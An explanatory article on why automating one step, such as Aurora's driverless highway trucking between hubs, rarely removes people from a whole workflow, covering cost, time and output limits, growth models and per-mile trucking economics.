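# Why automating one step rarely removes the human from an end-to-end workflow

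## What counts as removing the human from a workflow?

Automation seldom replaces people across a whole production process at once. A firm buys a machine that welds, sorts, drives or drafts, and people still do the work before, after and around it. How much this matters for jobs is disputed, partly because the terms are used loosely. "Driverless", "unmanned" and "fully automated" mean different things, and a business can be one without being the others. Freight is a useful example because goods pass through a visible series of places, and driverless trucks now carry commercial loads over one part of the journey.

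### One consignment, from factory to front door

Suppose a household in Houston orders a coffee machine made near Dallas. A loader stacks the box in a trailer with several hundred others and secures the load. A local driver hauls the trailer to a yard near the highway. A truck pulls it about 240 miles to Houston, where another local driver takes it to a depot. There the boxes go into piles, one for each delivery round. A van driver makes the round, parks, walks to the door and hands over the box.

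A step is the smallest unit of work, such as driving the highway leg or checking the load's papers. A workflow is the ordered set of steps that delivers one finished result, here a box in the customer's hands. A hand-off happens when goods or unfinished work pass between a machine and a person, or between two people, and it takes time and costs money.

An occupation, by contrast, is a category of worker in official statistics, whose members perform a bundle of steps. For *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers*, O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, gives its highest importance score, 91 out of 100, to checking the load's documents and to inspecting the cargo. The entry also lists coupling trailers, adding oil and fuel, logging working hours and collecting signatures. These scores don't measure time, and driving surely fills most of a long-haul driver's day. Still, a machine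 that drives takes over only one part of the bundle, and somebody has to do most of the rest.

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that develops self-driving trucks, described who that somebody is in its plan for hauls between its own terminals (Aurora, 2022). The table applies that plan to the coffee machine's journey.

| Part of the journey | Steps | Who performs them once a machine drives the highway leg |
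|---|---|---|
| Factory | Load the trailer, secure the cargo | Loader |
| Local haul | Drive to the Dallas terminal | Local driver |
| Dallas terminal | Check the trailer in, collect the bill of lading (the legally required paper on contents, origin and destination), drive the tractor past a sensor-calibration array, couple the trailer, inspect both, switch on the driving system | Terminal staff |
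| Highway haul | Drive to the Houston terminal | Machine, with remote specialists on call |
| Houston terminal | Inspect again, uncouple, refuel, clean, repair | Terminal staff |
| Local haul | Check trailer and papers, drive to the depot | Local driver |
| Depot | Sort boxes by delivery round | People, machines or both |
| Van round | Drive, park, walk to the door, hand over | Van driver |

Every human entry in the terminal rows is a leftover step, one that people still perform after machines have taken over the steps around it. Some of these steps, such as coupling and inspecting the trailer, are work that a truck driver would have done anyway and that other people now do. Driving past the calibration array is a new step that exists only because of the machine. The terminals also add hand-offs. One driver could have taken the trailer all the way from the factory to the Houston depot, whereas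 the plan passes it from a person to a machine and back to a person.

The table shows a plan from before the commercial launch, and Aurora intends to shorten it eventually by running trucks straight between warehouses and from distribution centres to stores. However, an Aurora manager named Phillips told Adler, a reporter for the trade outlet FreightWaves, that humans would operate the terminals for a long time, adding, "We need humans in the terminal anyhow".

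### Four outcomes that go by one name

"Removing the human" can mean that nobody performs the step, that nobody is present while it runs, that no step in the workflow needs a person, or that the occupation disappears. The consignment example shows how these four meanings differ.

A step can be automated while a person still watches it. Aurora launched driverless runs in Texas in spring 2025. Less than three weeks later, it moved an observer from the rear of the cab into the driver's seat, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, had requested the change, and the software kept driving. A spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that observers "do not operate or intervene" while the truck is in driverless mode, and that they help it get going again if it stops on the shoulder. Aurora has an obvious interest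 in describing the person behind the wheel as idle, so the statement alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence came later, when Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reported a new fleet running with the front seats empty, where nobody could have taken the wheel in time. The same article gives a total of nearly 440,000 "driverless miles" up to the end of June 2026. That figure includes trips with an observer on board, so it doesn't show how often the cab was empty.

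Conversely, a truck's cab could be empty while the driving stayed entirely manual, if a person steered it from an office over a video link. Aurora's trucks, by contrast, keep control of themselves throughout, though its command centre can offer suggestions when the software meets something unfamiliar. Aurora (2025) writes that "a human is in the loop".

Removing the driver from the cab leaves most of the table unchanged. Aurora's second-generation trucks of July 2026 need nobody on board, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), and the company planned to have 200 of them by the end of the year. If a tyre blows out, the truck pulls over and Aurora sends someone. The coffee machine still needs a loader, terminal staff, local drivers and someone to bring it to the door. Whether the cab is empty also depends on who built the truck. International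 builds the trucks that Aurora runs without anyone on board. Paccar's chief executive said the same month that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, as Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reported.

Even if machines did every step of delivering the coffee machine, from the loading dock to the doorstep, the occupation of truck driver would remain, because an occupation spans thousands of workflows and can lose many of them before it disappears. O*NET's category includes log-truck and tow-truck drivers, who had no part in this delivery, and everyone who hauls goods on roads that no driverless truck serves. Aurora had ten driverless routes in July 2026.

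The occupation of long-haul driver could also disappear first. Aurora (2025) lists terminal operators, fleet support technicians, command centre specialists and dispatch specialists among the jobs it has created. If people with titles like these took over all the remaining steps on every route, the statistics might one day show no long-haul drivers, even though a dozen people still helped move each box. The four outcomes therefore need not happen in a fixed order, and each needs its own evidence.

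### Augmentation, hours and headcount

Augmentation means that a machine performs a step while a person stays involved by directing it or checking the output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes augmentation from automation by whether a person verifies the output. If a data scientist asks an AI system to draft a report and then checks the draft, the drafting is augmented. If the system fetches the data and nobody looks at the result before the next AI step uses it, the fetching is automated. The paper calls this arrangement an AI chain.

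Trucking has a similar line between augmentation and automation. Engineers class adaptive cruise control and automatic braking as Level 2 driver assistance, which augments a driver who must still watch the road and take over when the system cannot cope. A Level 4 system drives without any human fallback, though only in set places and conditions. Remote guidance blurs the boundary a little, since a specialist may advise the truck at an accident scene, for example. It is cleanest to count the driving as automated and the guidance as a remaining human step with its own hours. When machines perform some steps of a workflow and people perform the others, as in the table, the workflow is partially automated.

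Hours matter because presence is a yes-or-no fact and says nothing about quantity. Suppose the highway haul took a driver four hours, all told, and consider three ways in which "one person remains" could be true of it afterwards:

- An observer rides along for the whole trip. Human time is still four hours, or 100% of what it was.
- A machine takes over 12 minutes of paperwork and the driver does everything else. Human time is 95% of what it was.
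- The truck drives itself and one remote specialist looks after 20 trucks at once. Human time is 12 minutes per haul, or 5%.

These numbers are invented, but real companies do choose between arrangements that differ this much. Aurora has two ways of covering the same leftover step, which is responding to a breakdown. Sometimes a member of its roadside assistance team rides in the rear seat, which takes up that person's time for the whole trip even if the truck never breaks down. On other trips, the company sends help when the truck stops and pays only for the time the rescue takes.

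Headcount is a third quantity, and it can move against hours. If each consignment takes *h* hours of human work, a firm ships *Q* consignments a year, and each employee works *H* hours a year, then the number of employees is

$$N = \frac{h \cdot Q}{H}$$

With *h* = 10, *Q* = 1 million and *H* = 2,000, the firm employs 5,000 people. If automation halves the hours per consignment, and cheaper shipping doubles the number of consignments, it still employs 5,000. The size of the payroll doesn't show that each consignment now takes half as much human work. A payroll can also shrink in a recession without any new machines. Any figure for "jobs lost to automation" therefore reflects changes in demand as well as technology.

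### Activities, not job titles

Economists usually call a step a "task", and this way of analysing work comes largely from Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They treated a job as a series of activities, such as moving an object or performing a calculation, and concluded that computers could do the "routine" ones, which a machine can complete by following explicit programmed rules. They then matched official job descriptions to American employment data for 1960 to 1998 and found that in industries that computerised quickly, routine work declined while problem-solving and communication increased. Their model accounted for 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within nominally identical occupations, which a study of job titles alone would have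 missed. They expected computers to take over much of picking and sorting but saw limited scope in truck driving, because nobody could write down the rules for it. Aurora's self-driving trucks have since made that forecast out of date. The method of analysing jobs task by task has held up better than their conclusion about which tasks computers could do.

Later work also considered what happens to the displaced labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, weighed the displacement of people from old activities against the creation of new ones in which people have the advantage. They attributed the slower employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker creation of new activities and slower productivity growth. In the standard version of the model, which Restrepo (2023) reviews in *Automation*, a machine replaces people completely, but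 only within a narrow activity; a robot that welds car parts, for example, does not design the car. Restrepo notes that the model can also allow for machines that need attendants, as when spinning and weaving machines tended by women and children replaced skilled artisans. People stayed in that workflow, but the artisans still lost their work. Demirer and colleagues object that the whole approach ignores the order in which people do things. This omission is serious for freight, because the hand-offs in the table occur where the machine's part of the sequence begins and ends.

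### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim is that when a machine takes over one step of a workflow, the workflow usually still needs a person for at least one other step. As the specialist with 20 trucks shows, it doesn't follow that most of the human work remains, though people often make that inference. Neither claim implies that the remaining people are better off. In a later paper, Autor came close to saying they are when he complained that journalists and experts overstate how far machines substitute for labour and ignore how machines make human work more valuable. That claim is about the value of the remaining steps, and it needs evidence about pay.

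Careless definitions could make the first claim true of every workflow. If the workflow includes whoever wrote the driving software, no workflow will ever be free of people. A fair boundary for the consignment runs from the loading dock to the front door and includes any work that grows with the number of boxes, such as inspections, remote guidance and tyre repairs, but not software design. The size of a step matters as well. If the entire journey is one step called "transport", automating it removes everybody by definition. If the journey is divided as finely as in the table, into some twenty human steps, automating one of them is very unlikely to remove everybody, so the first claim is quite safe but not very informative.

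The first claim would be wrong if automating one step regularly left whole workflows without people soon afterward. This could happen because the automated step was the last one that people performed, or because automating it made other steps unnecessary, as a driverless truck removes the need to log a driver's working hours. The second claim is much easier to refute, because it fails wherever human hours per consignment drop by more than half, however many people remain. Since the first claim is about what usually happens, a single example, such as a warehouse with nobody inside or a busy terminal in Dallas, can neither refute nor prove it.

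## How much can automating one step save?

Automating a step can save at most what the step cost before. Similar limits apply to the time saved and the output gained, but the three limits usually differ. A step may account for 40% of a workflow's cost and 5% of its duration, and have no effect on how much the workflow produces in a day.

### The limit on cost

Suppose a delivery costs $100, of which $40 pays for one step. If a machine performed that step for nothing, the delivery would cost $60. More generally, if a step takes a share *s* of the total cost *C*, making it free leaves a bill of (1 − *s*)*C*, and the output that a firm gets for each dollar rises by a factor of

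$$\frac{C}{(1-s)\,C} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

If the automated step accounts for 40% of the workflow's cost (*s* = 40%), eliminating that cost reduces the total by a factor of 1.67. The factor is only 1.11 at 10% and reaches 10 at 90%, so very large savings require automating nearly the whole workflow. Real machines also cost money, and one that halves the cost of the $40 step reduces the total from $100 to $80, a factor of 1.25.

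This calculation assumes the other steps stay the same. If the machine also makes some of them unnecessary, *s* should include their cost too. For a driverless truck, *s* starts with the cost of having a driver on the highway leg, which is much less than the cost of the whole delivery.

### The limit on time

The equivalent rule for time is Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If a machine does a fraction *p* of the work *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

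$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

If a machine does eight hours of a ten-hour job ten times faster, those eight hours shrink to 48 minutes. The other two hours don't change, so the whole job takes 2.8 hours, which is only about 3.6 times faster. If the machine did its part a hundred times faster, the whole job would be 4.8 times faster, and if it did its part instantly, 5 times faster.

The fraction *p* refers to elapsed time, including time when nobody is working. If a parcel spends 30 hours between factory and door, most of them waiting in depots, instant sorting would hardly change its arrival time. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a clerk prepares the papers while a loader fills the trailer, and the loading takes longer, automating the paperwork won't make the truck leave any sooner.

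### The limit on output

The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt popularised a different limit in his 1984 novel *The Goal*. His theory of constraints starts from the fact that a production line can't run faster than its slowest station. That station is the bottleneck, the step that limits the output or quality of the whole workflow. The table shows a line whose stations can handle 100, 60 and 80 units an hour.

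| Change | Capacity of each station (units an hour) | Output of the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 60, 80 | 60 |
| Double the first | 200, 60, 80 | 60 |
| Double the second | 100, 120, 80 | 80 |
| Double the second and third | 100, 120, 160 | 100 |

Doubling the first station's speed adds nothing to output. If the station runs at full speed, unfinished units only pile up faster in front of the second one. Doubling the second station's speed raises output by only a third, because the third station becomes the bottleneck.

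A machine at the first station could still be worth buying if it replaced several workers, since the firm would save their wages. It might even raise output if those workers could move to the second station.

### What the machine adds to the bill

The calculation so far leaves out the costs that automation adds. A machine has to be bought, maintained and supplied with work, and someone may have to check its output. Suppose that for the $40 step the machine and its upkeep cost $12 per delivery, two new hand-offs cost $4 each, and checking costs $5. The delivery now costs $85 instead of $60, and the gain falls from 1.67 times to 1.18 times. If the added costs came to $40, automation would save nothing.

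The cost of idle equipment is easy to overlook because it depends on the rest of the workflow. A machine that costs $600 a day to own adds $6 to each unit if it handles 100 units a day, and $60 if it handles 10. In the example above, the doubled first station can handle 200 units an hour but the line needs only 60, so the firm pays for a machine that could sit idle 70% of the time.

People still check an AI system's work because the last errors are expensive to remove, and at some point it is cheaper to pay a person to catch them. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates how much labour an AI system can replace as a firm spends more on adapting it. For sorting items into two classes, a small system could replace 80.4% of the labour and a medium-sized one 91.1%. With 500 classes, 1% more training raised the share replaced by about 0.54% at small scale but only 0.11% at medium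 scale.

A hand-off can also take more time than the machine saves. In a conversation with Ho for the research group Epoch AI, Stanford economist Phil Trammell recounts an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. Mishkin had to email Trammell about a subject and then discuss it on a call. A language model might have written the email faster, but Mishkin would then have had to absorb its wording before the call, so writing the email herself was quicker overall.

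### Why the leftover steps come to dominate the cost

If the automated step in the $100 delivery now costs $4, everything included, the total falls to $64. The leftover steps still cost $60, but their share of the total rises from 60% to 94% because the automated step costs less. Further improvements to the machine can save at most another $4, so the next large saving has to come from the steps that people still do.

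Rising wages then increase the share further. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that employers must raise pay even for work that isn't becoming more productive, because otherwise workers leave for jobs where productivity and pay are rising. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If pay for the leftover steps rises by 2% a year and the machine's cost stays at $4, those steps will cost $89 out of $93 after 20 years.

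Computers show the same effect across a whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though firms use vastly more computing power. In an earlier talk, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones explained that the price of computing had fallen faster than the quantity had grown. But as the rise in the 1990s shows, when something gets cheaper, buyers sometimes want so much more of it that they spend more in total.

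### An economy made of weak links

Jones and Tonetti build these ideas into a model of the American economy. Output *Y* depends on the amount *Y*ᵢ of each step that gets done. Leaving out weights for the importance of each step,

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad \sigma < 1$$

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one step can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, one step can't make up for another at all, and the economy behaves like Goldratt's production line. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + ..., which matches the way Amdahl adds up the times of the steps. With two steps at 2 units each, total output is 1. If one of them becomes infinite, total output rises only to 2. Whenever σ is below 1, every step is a "weak link" that can limit total output.

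Within a single step, by contrast, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms pick whichever is cheaper. If machines improve smoothly, a firm switches when a machine costs the same as a person, so the switch saves nothing at first. The firm gains afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would.

To fit the model to US data, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many steps machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential steps in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. They call this procedure "heroic". By this count, machines performed 33% of the steps in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human steps each year. With σ set at 0.3, in line with published estimates, machines' productivity at a given step grew at least 3.6 percentage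 points a year faster than people's. That result depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

Their best-known example concerns software, which makes up about 2% of GDP. If software became unlimited and free, output would rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The gain is about 2% with *s* = 2% and σ = 0.5, but only 0.9% at their preferred σ of 0.3. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, summarises this as "just 2% richer with infinite software". Making all cognitive labour free, which they put at a third of GDP, would add about 19% at σ = 0.3. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) gives the same figure.

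These figures hold the amount of every other step fixed, which means the programmers do no other work once software is free. If they and their equipment moved to other steps and were just as productive there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) instead. The gain from free software would then be 2.9%, which is still small, but the gain from free cognitive labour would rise from 19% to 78%. That is probably too generous, since an accountant may be less productive working as an electrician. σ might also fall after such a large change. *Comment on Barnett 2025* warns that economists have estimated such elasticities from modest changes, and that bottlenecks could tighten quickly if the supply of remote labour grew a thousandfold.

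A more basic reason not to read the 2% as a forecast is that it covers only what software does today, and free software would surely take over steps that people now perform. Jones and Tonetti's historical analysis suggests that automating more steps matters more than anything else. They estimate that if firms had automated no further steps after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its subsequent productivity growth (growth beyond what added labour and capital explain), even with machines improving as fast as they did.

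### How fast does the list of human steps shrink?

Critics mostly accept that weak links slow growth while people still perform them, but doubt that people will perform them for long. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that the historical trend comes from machines built for one purpose at a time, whereas AI systems now apply what they learn in one kind of work to another. The blogger expects robots that can do general labour by about 2030 and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that Jones and Tonetti assume new ideas improve all steps according to a fixed pattern, when in practice inventors would have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks.

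In other models, the outcome depends on how fast automation advances. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines take over new steps fast enough to overcome Baumol's cost disease, even though the steps are poor substitutes for one another, and the economy approaches full automation. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth explodes within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Both papers describe what would follow from rapid automation, not whether it will happen. Trammell suspects that models built on lists of steps get the timing wrong. If a machine has to master both the email and the call before anyone benefits, the gains will come later and more suddenly than those models predict.

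Jones and Tonetti base their case for a slow decline on history. By their measure, the rate of automation in American business has stayed near 2% a year since 1950 and has slowed slightly since 2000. Jones explains that electricity and computers took decades to raise output because firms first had to redesign factories and reorganise themselves. Another of his examples is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. The remaining steps are also likely to be the hardest to automate, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia at night.

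They also simulate a faster case, in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 in their March 2026 draft, and 13% in the figures Jones presented in May. Income then becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential steps always need a person. If the historical pattern continues instead, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

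The historical argument seems strongest for physical work and for changes that require firms to reorganise. Most of the remaining steps in freight are of these kinds. The argument is weaker for office work, where one AI system can learn many steps at once, and Jones and Tonetti find that automation in the software industry has been speeding up. Automating half of the steps that people still perform would take 41 years at 1.7% a year and seven years at 10%. Jones and Tonetti's data for private business end in 2023, which is too early to show which rate applies to AI agents.

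## Why do driverless trucks run between hubs?

Aurora's driverless service began with the highway part of the journey and left both ends to human drivers. Trailers switch between human-driven and driverless trucks at transfer hubs, which are yards near the highway. Highway miles are the easiest to automate and make up most of a long haul, but every hub adds a hand-off that costs money. Whether the savings on the highway cover those hand-offs depends mostly on the length of the haul and the price of the driving system.

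### How a trailer changes trucks

A typical American long-haul truck has a tractor, which holds the engine and the cab, and a trailer full of freight. Only the tractor has to change at a hub, so nobody unloads the freight. On the coffee machine's journey, a local driver's tractor pulls the trailer to the first hub, a driverless tractor pulls it to the second, and another local driver's tractor pulls it to the depot.

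The trailer can wait at either hub, so the local driver needn't arrive just as the driverless truck is leaving. With some planning, the driver can also take an incoming trailer back to the city instead of returning empty. But if the trailer waits 90 minutes at each hub, a ten-hour trip takes thirteen hours, a delay that matters for fresh food but hardly matters for bricks.

The closer a hub is to the highway, the less city driving the software has to handle and the more local drivers have to do. Aurora's trucks already do some city driving. The company's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) mentions 7 miles of surface streets on the way to and from the highway in Houston.

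Splitting a route between a driverless truck and human drivers adds the least work where the freight would have stopped anyway. McLane, a distributor that supplies chain restaurants, started a supervised pilot with Aurora between Dallas and Houston in 2023. By May 2026, when the two companies agreed to go driverless, the pilot had covered more than 280,000 miles and delivered over 1,400 loads, according to Trucking Dive (2026). Aurora's system drives the middle mile, between warehouses, terminals or hubs. McLane's own drivers handle the last mile, from the final depot to the customer, as Quartz reports. Goods for several restaurants presumably have to leave the long-haul trailer at a distribution centre whoever drives it, so the driverless leg adds little handling.

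### Why the highway came first

Paxton (2026) observes in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that trucking looks easy to automate because most of it is following a known route down a highway. On an interstate, a barrier or a wide strip of grass separates opposing traffic, there are no traffic lights, and pedestrians are rare. City streets have junctions, cyclists, double-parked vans and corners that a long trailer barely fits round.

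Even so, Paxton notes, self-driving trucks seemed close to success for years, and many of the companies building them failed. One difficulty is that a loaded truck at 65 miles an hour needs well over 100 metres to stop, so the software has to recognise a stalled car from far away. Aurora's newest lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, has a range of a kilometre. That gives the truck about 34 seconds' warning at highway speed, according to Ezzy (2026) in *Autonomous Trucking*, Aurora's presentation to California's transport commission.

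Weather also limits driverless trucks. Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) reported that fog, rain and high winds kept Aurora's fleet off the road about 40% of the time in 2025. A software update in early 2026 let the trucks drive in more of these conditions, but in July Aurora was still working on driving in light snow. These limits help explain why its routes are in the Sun Belt, the warm southern part of the United States.

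Preparing a highway route is also worth the work, because thousands of loads use the same road. Aurora approved the route between Dallas and Laredo for driverless trucks within six weeks of its first supervised runs there. But a loading dock may serve a single customer, and each dock has its own gate, yard layout and traffic.

### What the driver costs

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's non-profit research organisation, surveys carriers about their costs every year. ATRI (2026) puts the average cost of operating a truck in 2025 at $2.336 a mile, the highest in the survey's history. Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026) gives the driver's part of that cost, and ATRI's full report, *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), gives most of the other parts.

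| Item | Cost per mile, 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Driver wages | $0.818 | 35% |
| Driver benefits | $0.210 | 9% |
| Fuel | $0.482 | 21% |
| Truck and trailer | $0.404 | 17% |
| Repair and maintenance | $0.215 | 9% |
| Insurance premiums | $0.106 | 5% |
| Tyres | $0.050 | 2% |
| Tolls and other items | $0.051 | 2% |
| Total | $2.336 | 100% |

Driver wages and benefits come to $1.028 a mile, or 44% of the total cost. If automated driving were free, the cost would fall to $1.308 a mile, and a carrier would get 1.79 times as much haulage for each dollar.

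Aurora's chief financial officer, David Maday, told investors in March 2026 that the company planned to charge about 85 cents a mile. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网, reported that the target was "above" that figure by the summer. The fee covers the driving system and related services under a plan, due to start in 2027, in which the carrier buys and runs the truck. Aurora currently supplies the truck and insurance as well, for more than $2 a mile. At 85 cents, the fee would reduce the carrier's saving on the driver from $1.028 a mile to about 18 cents, or 8% of the total cost.

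Aurora has not yet shown that it can make money at these prices. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2 million from driverless and supervised loads and spent $7 million providing the service, excluding research and overheads, according to Aurora's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The company expects its newest hardware to cost less than half as much as the previous generation.

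### An illustrative haul

The following example is an illustration. Suppose a load travels 600 miles, of which 540 are on the highway, and a driverless truck does the highway part. The driving system costs $0.65 a mile, which is lower than any price Aurora has announced, and each of the two hand-offs costs $75. All other costs stay the same. With *D* highway miles and a fee of *f* dollars a mile, the carrier saves

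$$D\,(1.028 - f) - 2 \times 75$$

For this haul, the carrier saves 540 × $0.378 − $150, or about $54. It breaks even at $150 / $0.378, or about 397 highway miles. Over shorter highway distances, the hand-offs cost more than the driver would.

At Aurora's published price of $0.85, the same haul loses $54, and the break-even distance rises to 843 miles. The table shows the results for other arrangements at both fees.

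| Arrangement | Saving at $0.65 a mile | Saving at $0.85 a mile |
|---|---|---|
| 240 highway miles between hubs (roughly Dallas to Houston) | −$59 | −$107 |
| 540 highway miles between hubs | $54 | −$54 |
| 1,000 highway miles between hubs (roughly Fort Worth to Phoenix) | $228 | $28 |
| 600 miles from dock to dock, no hand-offs | $227 | $107 |
| 540 highway miles between hubs, with an observer who costs as much as a driver | −$501 | −$609 |

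The $75 hand-off cost is a guess, and the break-even distance depends heavily on it. At the 85-cent fee, the break-even distance would be about 450 miles if each hand-off cost $40, and about 1,350 miles if each cost $120, which is longer than any route Aurora runs.

A saving of $54 is only 4% of the $1,402 that the haul costs with a driver, but it is large compared with a trucking company's profit. ATRI found that operating margins at general truckload carriers were below 1% in 2025, so a carrier that kept the whole $54 could earn several times its usual profit on the load. The carrier wouldn't keep the extra profit for long, because competitors with the same trucks would cut their prices.

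### What the averages leave out

ATRI's figures are averages over all kinds of driving, and drivers cost more per mile when they drive slowly. A driver who costs $45 an hour costs $0.75 a mile at 60 miles an hour and $2.25 a mile at 20. The average therefore probably overstates what a driver costs per highway mile and understates the cost per city mile. In this example, the driver would cost less per highway mile than Aurora's 85 cents. Carriers pay many long-haul drivers by the mile, so at first they would save the full mileage rate on each automated mile. But local drivers left with only the slow miles would want a higher rate.

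Driverless trucks can make long trips faster because they do not have to stop for a driver to rest. American drivers may drive for at most 11 hours before they must take 10 hours off, and a truck with only one driver stands still during that time. At an average of 55 miles an hour, the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix take about 18 hours of driving, or about 28 hours for a lone driver including the rest. A driverless truck could arrive more than a third sooner, not counting stops for fuel. Aurora says it will cut the time in half, apparently assuming that a human driver loses several more hours to meals, parking and other delays. Two drivers who take turns can already keep a truck moving through the night, but the carrier has to pay both.

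A truck that spends less time parked can haul more. ATRI's average truck covered 85,991 miles in 2025. The driverless trucks Aurora operated for the carrier Werner averaged more than 4,000 miles a week in early 2026, or about 208,000 a year. Spreading the tractor's purchase cost over that many miles would cut it from the $0.283 a mile in ATRI's survey to about $0.12. That saving of 17 cents a mile would be almost as large as the 18 cents the carrier saves on the driver at Aurora's price. It would also turn the $54 loss on the 540-mile highway run into a gain of about $36 and cut the break-even distance from 843 miles to 436.

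That is close to the most a carrier could gain on the tractor by using it better. Trucks wear out with mileage as well as age, so a carrier that doubles the mileage will have to replace them sooner. Aurora chose Werner's trucks as an example of strong performance, and a fleet that bad weather stops 40% of the time couldn't match them. Carriers also need enough freight to fill the extra miles. In 2025, they cut their truck numbers by 2.4% and had no driver for another 10% of their trucks. Still, Aurora's forecast relies on heavy use. It expected 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, which at $2 a mile means 200,000 miles per truck each year.

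In July, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said that extra capacity and better use of trucks mattered much more to the customers signing up than the cost of drivers. Urmson has good reason not to advertise the product as a way to get rid of drivers, but his claim is supported by the fact that at 85 cents a mile there isn't much driver cost left to save.

Fuel savings might add to the gain. Ezzy's slides show a potential reduction in fuel use of up to 32%, which would be worth about 15 cents a mile, but the estimate comes from Aurora's own study. Driverless trucks probably cost more to buy, though, because they have backup systems that ordinary trucks lack.

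### Skipping the hubs

In the illustration, the haul that loses $54 between hubs at Aurora's price saves $107 if the truck drives itself from one loading dock to the other. Aurora and its customers therefore have a strong incentive to get rid of the hubs, and they have started to do so. In May 2026, Aurora announced a 200-mile route between Dallas and Oklahoma City with Volvo Autonomous Solutions, with trucks going directly to customers' facilities. One stated aim was to avoid extra hand-offs and drayage, the short hauls between a terminal and a customer. Aurora said the same month that it expected most of its 2026 revenue to come from runs between customer facilities.

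Aurora's move to driverless service at customer sites was at an early stage in July, when its new trucks were serving two such sites without a driver. On one route in West Texas, Aurora's trucks haul sand for oil wells for Detmar Logistics, from a mine in Monahans to Detmar's site in Midland. In February, that run still required a safety operator in the cab.

Kodiak, a rival developer in California, went straight to this kind of work. Its trucks have run without anyone in the cab for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, since December 2024, so the transfer hub isn't technically necessary. By the end of June 2026, Atlas had 35 trucks with Kodiak's system, which had logged more than 40,000 hours, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026).

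Sand, however, is unusually convenient freight. It moves in large volumes between a few fixed places, so a company can prepare both ends once and use them for every later load. A shipper that sends one trailer a month to each of fifty customers would have to prepare fifty yards, some of them in the middle of cities. For such freight, a hub and a local driver may remain cheaper for a long time. Distance matters too, because two hand-offs make up a much smaller share of the cost of a 1,000-mile haul than of a 200-mile one.

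### Deployment, and the person in the cab

Driverless highway freight was still very small in mid-2026. Aurora had five driverless trucks in the autumn of 2025 and ten in December. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) explains that the company then cut the number to free trucks for testing new routes. By late July it had about 25, but only "a handful" were the new International trucks with nobody behind the wheel. It planned to have 20 to 25 of those by the end of September. Its ten driverless routes linked Dallas with Houston and Laredo, and joined Fort Worth, El Paso and Phoenix. By the end of June it had completed nearly 440,000 driverless miles, about what four or five average American trucks would cover in the same 14 months.

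For most of that time, the trucks saved no labour on the highway. Paccar had asked for an observer in the driver's seat because some parts were prototypes, Trucking Dive reports. The observers hold commercial driving licences, and Aurora told Overdrive that they are on duty throughout and get breaks for meals and the toilet. The limit on driving hours doesn't apply to them because they don't drive. It does apply to a safety driver, who is there to take over from the software. A truck with a safety driver therefore loses both gains, since the carrier still pays for a driver and the truck still has to stop.

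An observer cancels only the first gain, but that is enough to make the business unprofitable. If the observer costs as much as a driver, the 540-mile highway run costs $501 more than it did before automation, even at the lower fee of 65 cents. A cheaper observer wouldn't solve the problem, because the highway leg takes nine hours at 60 miles an hour, and the $54 saving would cover at most $6 an hour. The calculation is the same whether the person on board sometimes takes the wheel or only sits in the rear seat as roadside help.

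The industry hasn't agreed on when to remove the onboard observer. Volvo had scheduled driverless runs with Aurora's system for early 2027, but Paccar had not set a date. In May, McLane's loads had approval for driverless runs, but an observer was still on board. Aurora declined to say whether McLane would move to the new fleet.

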